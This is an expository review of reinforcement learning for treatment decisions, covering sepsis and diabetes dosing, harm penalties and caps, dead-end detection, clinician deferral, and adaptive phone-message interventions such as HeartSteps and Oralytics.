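A program that avoids treatments doctors rarely give may learn only to imitate their usual choices. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) found that implicit Q-learning, another widely used cautious method, did this on sepsis records, but a version with a penalty based on the distance to the nearest recorded cases did not. When Pace, Yèche and colleagues hid all 14 variables, conservative Q-learning scored almost the same as imitation.

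When nothing was hidden, though, conservative Q-learning beat imitation by 2.8 points. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that, of the methods they tested, only conservative Q-learning could beat imitation on several sets of human demonstrations in simulated tasks. GLUCOSE's recommended dose exactly matched the clinicians' dose in only 27.3 per cent of cases in Boston and 20.3 per cent elsewhere, so the policy was clearly not a copy of theirs, although some of the other doses may have differed by just one unit.

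The strength of the penalty, α, determines which outcome is more likely. Suppose the records of the 200 patients do include severity. Doctors gave the drug to 20 per cent of mild cases, and it raised the value of their outcomes from 80 to 90. Under the simpler version of conservative Q-learning, treating mild cases scores 90 − 4α and not treating them scores 80 − 0.25α. The program treats them if α is below about 2.7 and leaves them untreated, as doctors usually did, if α is higher.

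A hospital can't try several values of α on patients, so it has to compare them by off-policy evaluation, with the weaknesses described earlier, or in a simulator. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on fixed data and then tests them on simulated patients. The quality of the recorded care also matters. In simulated walking tasks, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random behaviour in its data rose.

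### What no algorithm can repair

Pessimism can keep a policy from choosing a treatment that doctors never used, but it can't show whether that treatment would have saved lives. It also leaves the reward unchanged, so a program that scores a glucose of 190 above one of 100 will still do so. Learning a simulator from the same records doesn't solve the problem either. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a wrong simulator can amplify bias, and calls for limits based on uncertainty and clinical plausibility, followed by prospective validation.

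Zhao likewise argues that conservative Q-learning reduces extrapolation but can't recover a causal effect that the data don't identify. Zhao treats the algorithm's caution as evidence of its statistical behavior, not as proof of clinical safety. The guarantees in this section are best read the same way, since each depends on an assumption that the records can't confirm.

Better data can sometimes solve problems that a better algorithm can't. If the hospital in the example had recorded severity, ordinary Q-learning without pessimism would have learned that the drug helped both groups and recommended it for everyone.

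## How can harm be limited, and what does that cost in benefit?

Even with perfect data, a program that maximises average benefit can choose a treatment that seriously injures some patients, as long as it helps enough others. Researchers have four main ways to prevent this. They can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, cap the expected amount of harm, forbid certain treatments, or make the program improve the worst outcomes instead of the average.

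An invented drug with three doses shows how these methods differ.

| Dose | Patients helped | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1% |
| Medium | 62% | 4% |
| High | 66% | 10% |

A program that counts only benefit gives everyone the high dose. Compared with the medium dose, that helps four more patients in 100 and seriously harms six more.

### A penalty in the reward

With a penalty, each dose's score is its benefit minus λ times its harm. λ is the number of patients who must benefit to make up for one serious harm.

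| λ | Low | Medium | High | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 60 | 61 | High |
| 1 | 49 | 58 | 56 | Medium |
| 3 | 47 | 50 | 36 | Medium |
| 5 | 45 | 42 | 16 | Low |

The chosen dose switches from high to medium at a λ of 0.67 and from medium to low at a λ of 4. Two doctors who set λ at 1 and 3 would both give the medium dose, even though they disagree a good deal about how bad the harm is.

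A penalty discourages harm but doesn't set a limit on it. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice. Two of the four hazards were overtreatment: giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, and giving the maximum fluids to one who already had too much. The other two were undertreatment: giving little or no treatment for very low blood pressure, and giving no fluids to a patient who had low blood pressure and probably needed them.

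Doctors made hazardous choices in 2.2 per cent of the recorded decisions, compared with 2.0 per cent for the original policy and 1.9 per cent for the policy retrained with the penalty. The penalty therefore removed only about one in 17 of the original policy's hazardous choices.

It is unclear how much benefit was lost, if any. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but Festor and colleagues point out that the new reward is harsher, so a lower score was to be expected. Scoring both policies with the original reward would have been a fairer test. The estimates are also hard to believe, because on a scale that ends at 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died.

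### Who should set the weight?

Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 points was needed to change the policy's behaviour. That is a sensible way to tune a program, but the number doesn't measure how bad the hazards are for patients.

The weight given to a harm can determine who gets a treatment. Intensive glucose control reduces major complications in the blood vessels but causes more episodes of severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). *Estimation of individual beneficial and adverse effects of intensive glucose control* used a randomised trial of 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes to estimate both effects for each person over five years. If one of these episodes counts as much as a major vascular event, intensive control has a net benefit for 85 per cent of patients. If it counts half as much, the figure is 99 per cent.

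The right weight also differs between patients. Someone who lives alone and fears passing out may reasonably choose a higher weight than someone who has already had a heart attack. Clinicians can ask patients with diabetes what they prefer, but our patient in intensive care may be too ill to answer, so her hospital has to choose a weight in advance. It should publish that weight and the range of weights that would give the same recommendations.

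Researchers can also train a policy for each of many weights and let the users choose among the results. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, did this for urinary infections. Doctors must prescribe an antibiotic days before the laboratory reports which drugs will work. Broad-spectrum drugs are more likely to work, but overusing them breeds resistance. The reward for each prescription was

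$$r=\omega\,Y+(1-\omega)(1-C)$$

where Y is 1 if the drug works against the patient's bacteria, C is 1 if it is broad-spectrum, and ω sets the balance.

The laboratory tested every sample against all four antibiotics in the study, so the records show how each drug would have performed, including those the doctor didn't prescribe. The team therefore didn't need off-policy evaluation. The table gives results for 3,941 samples that the team kept out of training.

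| | Ineffective antibiotic | Broad-spectrum antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy with nearly the same broad-spectrum use | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy with almost no broad-spectrum use | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies did better than the doctors on both measures, so limiting harm doesn't have to reduce benefit relative to current care. There is still a trade-off between the two policies, since moving from the first to the second avoids about 1,160 broad-spectrum prescriptions but adds about 70 ineffective ones, or one for every 16 avoided. A hospital can use these reliable figures to debate whether the exchange is worthwhile, although a drug that works in the laboratory doesn't always cure the patient.

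### A cap on expected harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a separate limit:

$$\max_\pi\ V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le d$$

Here V_r is the expected total reward under policy π, V_c is the expected total harm, and *d* is the cap. Suppose the hospital sets a cap of 5 per cent for the drug with three doses. Giving everyone the medium dose harms only 4 per cent, so the program can give one patient in six the high dose:

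$$\tfrac56\times4+\tfrac16\times10=5\qquad\qquad\tfrac56\times62+\tfrac16\times66\approx62.7$$

Programs usually find such a policy with a *Lagrangian*, which turns the cap back into a penalty and adjusts the weight automatically:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-d)$$

The program starts with λ at zero and chooses the high dose. That breaks the cap, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.67, the program switches to the medium dose, which is under the cap, so λ falls again. λ settles at 0.67, where the two doses score the same and a mixture of them meets the cap exactly.

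By setting a cap on harm, the hospital has therefore unintentionally chosen how to weigh harm against benefit. Among 600 patients, the capped policy helps four more and seriously harms six more than giving everyone the medium dose would. A doctor who thinks a serious harm is at least as bad as a missed benefit would reject that exchange, but the program allows any additional harm within the cap if it increases benefit.

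The cap also doesn't specify which patients get the high dose. If the patients are all alike, the program in effect chooses among them at random. If it can identify those who stand to gain, it can do much more good under the same cap. Suppose the high dose helps an extra 22 patients in 100 within one recognisable sixth of the population, and only an extra 0.4 in 100 among everyone else. The average gain is still 4 points. Giving the high dose only to that sixth meets the same cap and helps 65.7 per cent of patients.

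Statisticians have used caps of this kind for diabetes. In 2018, Wang, Fu and Zeng proposed a rule for choosing insulin treatment that maximises average benefit while keeping average risk under a limit. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several stages of treatment, with a separate cap at each stage. This prevents a program from taking all the permitted risk in one step. But small risks add up. If each of 18 decisions carries a 1 per cent risk of serious harm, about 17 per cent of patients will be harmed at least once.

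### Caps for sepsis treatment

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies caps to treatment with fluids and vasopressors, using data from 18,923 intensive-care stays. Harm accumulates when a patient's blood oxygen saturation is below 92 per cent or urine output is below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour. A third cap, called the guardian, limits how often the policy leads to combinations of patient state and treatment unlike those in the records.

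The guardian addresses a gap in conservative Q-learning, which penalises rare treatments but not rare states. A series of common doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover, where the program's predictions are unreliable.

| Policy | Estimated mortality | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.32% | – |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 5.53% | 0.909 |
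| Learned disease model with guardian | 2.32% | 0.571 |
| Learned disease model with guardian and caps on harm | 1.38% | 0.549 |

Adding the caps on harm did not raise estimated mortality, so they caused no visible loss of benefit. Without the guardian, the policies based on a disease model almost never matched clinicians' decisions, and the team could not estimate mortality under these policies.

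The mortality figures are hard to trust. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors are unlikely to prevent 78 per cent of deaths, and the policies that differ most from what doctors did have the largest estimated gains. The reward is also odd because it is 1 divided by the organ-failure score, so an improvement from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 points, while one from 12 to 6 adds about 0.08.

The caps also limit only expected totals. If most patients have plenty of oxygen, the policy can meet its cap while a few spend hours well below 92 per cent.

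### Forbidding a treatment

A hard exclusion removes a treatment from the list of choices. If the hospital forbids the high dose, everyone gets the medium one, and the drug helps 62 per cent of patients and harms 4 per cent. The share of patients helped is 0.7 percentage points lower than under the 5 per cent cap if all patients are alike, and 3.7 points lower if the program could have picked out the sixth of patients who gain most from the high dose.

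A nurse can check an exclusion, such as a dose limit, for a single patient, which is impossible with a limit on an average. Exclusions also work when the program's estimates are wrong, because no estimated benefit can override them.

A ban on hazardous doses can rule out a dose that some patients need. Festor and colleagues classed the maximum vasopressor dose as hazardous when mean blood pressure is above 95, but they note that doctors deliberately aim for high pressure in some patients, such as those with brain injuries. A ban would need an exception for those patients, or a doctor who can overrule it.

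### Dead-ends

A program can learn from data to rule out some treatments. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead-end* as a state from which death follows whatever the team does. The paper's program looks for treatments that are likely to lead to a dead-end, which takes less data than looking for the best treatment.

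The program gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable Q-value of a treatment, Q_D, is then minus the lowest possible chance of death after it. The policy must satisfy

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

so it may choose a treatment with at least an 80 per cent chance of death no more than 20 per cent of the time. A second network, which earns 1 point for recovery, provides a check.

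This rule can't always be followed. Suppose our patient has only two options and at least a 60 per cent chance of dying after either. The policy may choose each at most 40 per cent of the time, which leaves at least a fifth of cases with no permitted treatment. The rule is better suited to giving warnings than to choosing treatments.

Fatemi and colleagues tried the program on 19,611 patients with sepsis. Among patients who died, it flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. But survivors are much more common, so even a low false-positive rate can make a sizeable share of the flags wrong. If those rates applied to the whole test group, in which 282 patients died and 2,660 survived, the program would raise about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones.

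Fatemi and colleagues take the flags as evidence that some treatments reduced patients' chances of survival. They note that patients who survived and those who died had looked similar on recorded measurements until shortly before the first flag, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The data also count a patient as dead once staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop treatment, so some "dead-ends" may be decisions to end care. A doctor who took such a flag literally might give up on a patient who could recover, and the researchers warn against using the flags alone to withhold treatment.

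*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the idea to antimicrobial drugs that treat sepsis but can damage the kidneys. Its model estimates benefit and safety separately and predicts eight outcomes for each drug. It warns when a patient's state passes a safety threshold and advises against the riskiest drugs. Its AUROC scores are 0.852 for predicting death in intensive care and 0.923 for predicting dialysis, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores are good, but they don't show that avoiding a drug would have saved the patient's kidneys, or that another drug would have controlled the infection equally well.

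### Improving the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* is the average outcome among the worst-off share of patients, α. For an outcome Y, where higher is better, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_c\Big[c-\frac1\alpha\,E\big[\max(c-Y,\,0)\big]\Big]$$

Suppose a patient scores 100 if the drug helps, −100 if it causes serious harm, and 0 if it does neither. With the medium dose, the ten worst-off patients in every 100 are the four who are harmed and six who get no benefit, so their average score is −40. The formula also gives −40, with *c* = 0.

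| Dose | Average of all patients | Average of the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | −10 |
| Medium | 58 | −40 |
| High | 56 | −100 |

A program that protects the worst-off tenth of patients chooses the low dose. That spares three patients in 100 from serious harm but deprives 12 of a benefit, and the loss to those 12 doesn't affect the score because they are outside the worst-off tenth. The program would choose the medium dose only if α, the worst-off share it protects, were above 41 per cent.

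*Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) instead optimises a quantile, the outcome at a chosen cut-off. A quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. With the cut-off at the worst 5 per cent, the low and medium doses both score 0, because each harms fewer than five patients in 100. The method can also include a cap on risk across the population or a combined score for benefit and risk, either of which could separate the two doses.

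*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), like GLUCOSE, estimates the range of possible outcomes as well as the average, and it bases its warnings about dead-ends on that range. Because severe outcomes are rare, these warnings may depend on data from very few patients.

### Offering several treatments

A program can also leave part of the decision to the clinician. A *set-valued policy* recommends every treatment that is nearly as good as the best one. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, define the set as

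$$\pi(s)=\{a:\ Q^\pi(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

where V* is the best achievable value and ζ (zeta) is the loss the hospital will accept, for example 5 per cent. The Q-value assumes that the clinician will pick the worst treatment in the set at every later decision. Without this precaution, losing 5 per cent of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions would cost 60 per cent in all.

The medium dose averages 58 in the scores above, so a 5 per cent margin allows any dose that scores at least 55.1. The clinician may choose the medium or the high dose, and can pick the medium one if they know that the patient's kidneys are weak. But the two doses count as nearly equal even though the high dose harms two and a half times as many people, so the set of allowed doses depends on the penalty weight as much as a single recommendation does.

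Tang and colleagues tested the method on 20,940 patients with sepsis, using survival as the only reward. With a 5 per cent margin, half of the states had more than one option. The estimated value was 84.3 using one doubly robust method, compared with 91.6 for the best single policy, and 89.7 using another, compared with 92.2. Doctors' care scored 73.1. The team counted 2,801 of 4,189 test stays as usable, but the effective sample size, calculated from the weights, may be far smaller.

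Sicker patients got fewer options. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the choice of treatment matters more for them. The definition also contributes, because a 5 per cent margin is 4.5 points on a value of 90 but only half a point on a value of 10. In some states, the program rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equal to no treatment. The team suspects that these patients were so ill that neither option made much difference. A doctor would learn very little from being offered both. *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a related method for single decisions.

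### Deferral

A program can also learn when to defer to the clinician. Boominathan and colleagues added deferral to their antibiotic policy as if it were another drug. The reward for deferring is the reward for the doctor's prescription plus a small bonus. A larger bonus makes the program defer more often and choose the drug itself only in cases where doctors tend to choose badly.

When the program deferred 45 per cent of cases, it cut ineffective prescriptions by 2.0 percentage points among the cases it kept, compared with 3.1 points when it deferred 85 per cent. The advice was better at the higher deferral rate but reached far fewer patients, so the average reduction across all cases fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. A hospital might still accept the smaller overall reduction, since doctors who see fewer alerts are more likely to pay attention to them.

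When a program makes repeated decisions, it also matters when it hands over to a doctor. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares the value of deferring now with that of waiting until the next decision. If our patient's blood pressure is falling, a doctor may be able to do less for her after four more hours under the program. In that case, it is better to defer now, even if the program's next dose looks acceptable.

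### When caution causes harm

Too much caution can leave patients undertreated. In *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, Lee and Liu (2026) simulated a ward of 200 patients in which bacteria spread from person to person for 30 days. Drug-sensitive and resistant bacteria compete within each patient. A program chooses a narrow-, intermediate- or broad-spectrum antibiotic, and its reward includes a penalty for resistance in the patient and across the ward.

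In the main experiment, the penalty strength was 0.4. Compared with random prescribing, the policy reduced the average resistant share of patients' bacteria from 62.6 to 48.2 per cent and raised the cure rate from 32.9 to 48.2 per cent. But it chose the broad-spectrum drug more often, in 57 per cent of decisions compared with 34 per cent.

Lee and Liu then trained policies with penalties of 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The strongest penalty produced the most resistance and the fewest cures. The policy trained with it almost never used the broad-spectrum drug. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections therefore cleared slowly, so patients stayed infectious for longer and spread more resistant bacteria. A fixed rule that banned the drug led to more resistance and fewer cures than any of the three learned policies.

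The poor result under the strongest penalty probably reflects failed training more than a real trade-off. The policies trained with weaker penalties led to less resistance and more cures, so they would probably have scored better under the strongest penalty too. Lee and Liu trained only one policy at each strength, and another training run might have turned out differently. The result for the ban also depends on the drug it substituted in severe cases, the intermediate one, which in this model is the worst of the three at killing resistant bacteria. The simulation uses no hospital data, so it shows that a strong penalty can backfire but not whether one would in a real ward.

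Undertreatment may be common. Festor and colleagues found 29,089 recorded moments with a mean blood pressure below 55, and in 54 per cent of them doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Some of those decisions were probably deliberate, because the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other ways. But a safety rule that checks only for excessive doses would not have flagged any of them.

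One remedy is to count harm from the illness as well as from the drug. Suppose 30 per cent of the patients whom the hypothetical drug neither helps nor harms develop organ failure. Total serious harm is then 15.7 per cent with the low dose, 14.2 per cent with the medium dose and 17.2 per cent with the high dose. This makes the medium dose the safest, whereas the low dose was safest when only harm from the drug was counted.

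No dose meets the 5 per cent cap any more, because the illness alone causes more harm than the cap allows. For a dangerous illness, a hospital could instead require that total serious harm be no higher than under its current care.

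## How can a policy adapt to new patients and hospitals?

A dose cap that suits most patients can be too low for someone who responds weakly to the drug, and a policy that works in one hospital can fail in another. A policy can adapt to a patient's recorded features, such as age and blood pressure, and to how that patient responds to treatment over time. A hospital can also refit the policy to its own patients and current practice.

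A fixed policy can adapt to a patient's recorded features. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) describe a neural network that recommends insulin doses from the past two hours of glucose readings, insulin, meals and exercise. They trained and tested it on eight weeks of past records from 12 people. Its advice changes with these inputs, but two people with identical inputs get the same dose, even if one is twice as sensitive to insulin.

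The results are also worrying. Taku and colleagues report an average glucose of 80 mg/dL, with 64 per cent of readings between 70 and 180. If both figures describe the same readings, at least 16 per cent must have been below 70, which is dangerously low for someone taking insulin.

### Learning how one patient responds

A *hidden-parameter Markov decision process* allows for differences that the record doesn't show. It adds a number, or a short list of numbers, that describes how a particular patient responds to treatment. This hidden parameter, ξ (xi), stays the same for one patient but differs between patients. A program uses past patients to learn which values of ξ are common and how they affect the transitions. It then updates its estimate for a new patient after every treatment:

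$$P(\xi\mid\text{history})\ \propto\ P(\xi)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\xi)$$

In the first example, our patient had a 50 per cent chance of settling if the team raised her vasopressor dose. Suppose that figure is an average over two equally common types of patient. One type tolerates the drug well and settles after 80 per cent of raises, and the other settles after 20 per cent. At first, raising her dose is worth 6.78 points and holding it is worth 7.66. If she settles after one raise, there is an 80 per cent chance that she tolerates the drug well, and another raise is worth 7.49, still less than holding. If she also settles after a second raise, that chance is 94 per cent and a further raise is worth 7.82, so the program recommends it.

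But the program can learn this only if somebody raises the dose. It first recommends holding the dose, which gives no information about how she tolerates a raise. To adapt to her responses, it has to try treatments that look slightly worse or wait for clinicians to depart from its advice.

*Partial pooling* is a simple way to combine one patient's responses with everyone else's. Suppose a standard dose increase raises blood pressure by an average of 6 mmHg across all patients, but by an average of 4 in the woman on the drip. If the variance is 4 between one patient's responses and 1 between different patients' true averages, the best estimate for her after *n* responses is

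$$\frac{n}{n+4}\times 4+\frac{4}{n+4}\times 6$$

The 4 in the weights is the ratio of the two variances. After four responses, her own average gets half the weight and the estimate is 5 mmHg. The table compares the average squared error of three estimates.

| Responses seen | Weight on her own average | Error using everyone's average | Error using only her own | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
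| 1 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Partial pooling helps most when there are few responses to learn from, as is usual in intensive care. Our patient faces only 18 decisions in three days, and most of them won't be dose increases. Her response may also change as the infection clears or gets worse, but the formula assumes it stays constant.

### MedGym: how much could a personal policy gain?

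In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 770 patients with sepsis. Each simulator combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network fitted to that patient's own record. The team set aside 70 patients and compared three policies on each: an individual policy trained on the patient's own simulator, a cluster policy trained on a model of ten similar patients, and a population policy trained on a model of 100 patients. The policies controlled oxygen, vasopressors and fluids for 96 simulated hours.

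Wang and colleagues measured safety separately from benefit, as the share of time a patient's lactate was below 4 mmol/L. They included the time between decisions so that dangerous periods would still count when a policy checked the patient less often.

| Policy | Organ-failure score at 96 hours (lower is better) | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 5.63 | 97.5% |
| Cluster | 6.61 | 91.5% |
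| Population | 7.34 | 89.2% |

The individual policy beat the population policy in 91 per cent of patients, and the cluster policy did so in 71 per cent. In a version where the policies also set the time between decisions, the cluster policy again had a better organ-failure score than the population policy. It had slightly less time with safe lactate (88.4 against 89.4 per cent), but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

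The team also simulated acute low blood pressure, using a synthetic dataset and ten test patients. With fixed decision times, individual policies kept mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above for 78 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for population policies. This measure doesn't penalise pressure that is too high.

These gains are an upper bound, because the individual policy was trained and tested on the same simulator. That simulator was built from the patient's entire record, which doesn't exist when a real patient arrives. Even the cluster policy needs more information than a hospital would have at the start of treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their equations include a patient parameter ξ, but it only labels each simulator, and no program infers it from a patient's first few hours.

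Another weakness of the sepsis score is that a policy can improve it immediately by giving less vasopressor. The organ-failure score rises with the dose, and the reward subtracts an additional penalty for using the drug. Blood pressure is not one of the simulator's six variables, so the simulator cannot capture any drop caused by the lower dose.

More personal data also didn't help every algorithm. When the team trained conservative Q-learning on fixed records, the cluster policy did worse than the population policy. In the Oxford thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) tested common algorithms on four simulated tasks: chemotherapy, combined radiotherapy and chemotherapy, sepsis, and glucose control. The algorithms performed inconsistently when the simulations included noise, missing measurements and differences in how patients respond to drugs. A good result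 in one simulated population is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm will suit another.

### Experimenting with phone messages

Trying out treatments is much easier to justify when the treatment is a phone message. HeartSteps, an app for people with mildly raised blood pressure, decides five times a day whether to suggest some physical activity. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the app with 91 users. The reward was based on the number of steps the user took in the 30 minutes after each decision. The app never sent a suggestion if the phone's sensors showed that the user might be driving.

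Each user had a separate model, which started from the results of a pilot study and changed every night as that person's data came in. The model estimated the benefit of a suggestion and how uncertain that estimate was. The app then sent the suggestion with probability

$$P(\text{send})=P(\text{benefit}>\eta),\ \text{kept between 0.2 and 0.8}$$

where η (eta) is a threshold that allows for the risk that too many messages will make people ignore later ones. Suppose the threshold is zero and the estimated benefit is one standard deviation above it. The probability that the suggestion helps is then 84 per cent, so the app sends it 80 per cent of the time.

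With these bounds, the app keeps testing both options, so it can detect if a user changes. The data are also far better than hospital records for evaluating other policies, because the program sets the probabilities itself. Researchers therefore know them exactly, and no unrecorded impression can influence who gets a message. The bounds also limit the importance-sampling factor for a single decision to at most 1/0.2, or 5.

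Oralytics uses the same approach to encourage toothbrushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics who received a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, Oralytics decided whether to send each patient a prompt before their usual brushing time.

With only 140 decisions per person, the team chose full pooling, which meant using one model for everybody and updating it each Sunday. They later tested this choice by simulating the trial 500 times from its own data. Full pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, and separate models for each person gave 69.4. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds has no practical effect on dental health. They did not compare either option with partial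 pooling.

The program also could not change the time of day at which it sent prompts. Participants reported their usual brushing times at the start, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that the prompt times then stayed fixed throughout the trial. If somebody started going to bed two hours later, the program could learn that evening prompts had stopped working but could not reschedule them.

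### When the software fails

A program that learns during use can go wrong even if no one changes it. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sort problems into red, yellow and green levels. Red problems include sending far too many messages or using probabilities outside the agreed bounds. Yellow problems include crashes and missing data, for which the program has a prepared fallback. Staff only need to document green problems so that later analyses can account for them.

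Every morning, Oralytics sent each person's phone a schedule for all of their remaining days. If the server went down, the phones followed the last schedule they had received. This happened twice, affecting 23 and 24 people. If the program couldn't build a schedule, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. Oralytics stored faulty data but did not learn from them.

Neither Oralytics nor MiWaves, a similar app for reducing cannabis use, sent an unreasonable number of messages or broke its probability bounds. But on the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, the learning program did not receive the update, and one person received a decision meant for another. The team fixed the fault within a day. The mistake was harmless with phone messages, but with insulin it could kill someone, and a coin toss would be an unacceptable fallback.

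### Is the personalisation real?

A program that makes random choices can appear, by chance, to have discovered a pattern. Ghosh and colleagues developed a test for this using HeartSteps. They first counted the users for whom, on at least 90 per cent of days, the program's forecasts either all favoured sending suggestions or all favoured not sending them. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this standard.

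The team then simulated the trial 500 times, assuming suggestions had no effect and rerunning the learning program each time. About 20 per cent of these simulated trials produced a count more extreme than 18, so the total could easily be due to chance. But in the real trial, 17 of the 18 forecasts favoured sending suggestions, more than in any simulated trial. When the team examined the 18 users individually, 13 had patterns that were unlikely to arise by chance.

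They used the same method to test whether the program had learned to treat people differently in different situations. For 39 of 60 users, its forecasts consistently depended on whether their recent step counts at that time of day had been regular or erratic. No simulated trial produced that many such users. The result for location also passed the test, with forecasts consistently depending on it for seven of 12 users. The designers had expected engagement with the app to matter, but only four of 43 users showed a consistent pattern, fewer than chance would produce.

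This is good evidence that the program learned something, but not that each person needed a separate policy. If suggestions help most people, a fixed rule could send more of them. Most of the 39 users also benefited more when their steps had been regular, and a single shared rule could include that too. A better test of individual adaptation would compare the separate models with one shared model that uses the same features.

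Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 situations in the first Oralytics trial. The program had learned that prompts helped in the evening if a person had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts didn't help in the morning if the person was already brushing well and using the app. The program seemed to have learned that prompts helped people who brushed badly in the morning, but the test showed that this was probably luck.

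### Do adaptive messages improve behaviour?

The largest trial so far compared a learned method of choosing messages with simpler methods. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to one of four groups. One group got no additional messages. The others got one message a day, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a program that the team retrained each week on everybody's data.

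| Extra daily steps with learned messages, compared with | After 1 month | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | No significant difference |
| Fixed rules | 238 | No significant difference |

The two-month comparison was the main one, so the trial shows that learned messages are better than none but not that the learning itself has a lasting benefit. The analysis covered only 7,711 of the participants, and the results could be biased if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The article is also inconsistent about how often the program chose messages at random. One reading gives 20 to 30 per cent and another gives 70 to 80 per cent. The higher rate would make the learned messages hard to distinguish from random ones.

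Oralytics has less evidence of benefit. Its first trial had a single group, so there was nobody without the app for comparison, according to the registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*. A follow-up trial will compare two groups, with 230 participants in total, and is listed as running from January 2026 to September 2027 (Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*). Everyone will get the toothbrush, but only one group will get the coaching (Biotech Hunter's copy, *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*). The trial can test whether the coaching works as a whole, but not whether a program that learns does better than a fixed schedule of prompts.

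### A new hospital, or the same one a year later

Some changes affect only the mix of patients. If a hospital starts treating more people with kidney disease, a policy that handles each of them correctly doesn't need to change. Other changes affect what the data indicate about a patient. For example, if doctors in the training data gave vasopressors in the first hour only to patients close to collapse, the policy will have learned that early vasopressor use is a sign of extreme illness. If a new hospital gives the drug early to almost everyone, the policy will overestimate how ill they are and may recommend far too much treatment.

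Zhao warns that different staffing or record-keeping alone can make a policy fail in a second hospital, and recommends testing it across time periods, protocols and staffing levels as well as across sites. A robust Markov decision process can prepare a policy for anticipated changes. For unanticipated ones, the hospital needs local data. Partial pooling also works across hospitals, as it does across patients. A new hospital starts from the shared estimates and relies more on its own as its records accumulate. This reduces sampling error but not hidden confounding in the local records.

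Using a policy also makes new data less useful for updating it. If clinicians follow the policy in 95 per cent of decisions, only 50 of 1,000 new decisions will depart from it, probably in unusual patients. Retraining on those records can make the policy look right because clinicians rarely tried the alternatives. HeartSteps avoids this by continuing to randomise, which a hospital can do only when doctors consider the options equally reasonable.

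### Keeping a changing policy readable

A fixed policy goes out of date as patients, drugs and routines change. But a policy that keeps changing is hard to check, because the version clinicians approved may no longer be in use. HeartSteps recalculated each user's model every night, so its 91 users could have had more than 7,000 versions in total over 90 days, too many for a committee to review. Oralytics updated one shared model weekly, which produced about 40 versions in the whole trial, and a committee could review that many if the policies were short.

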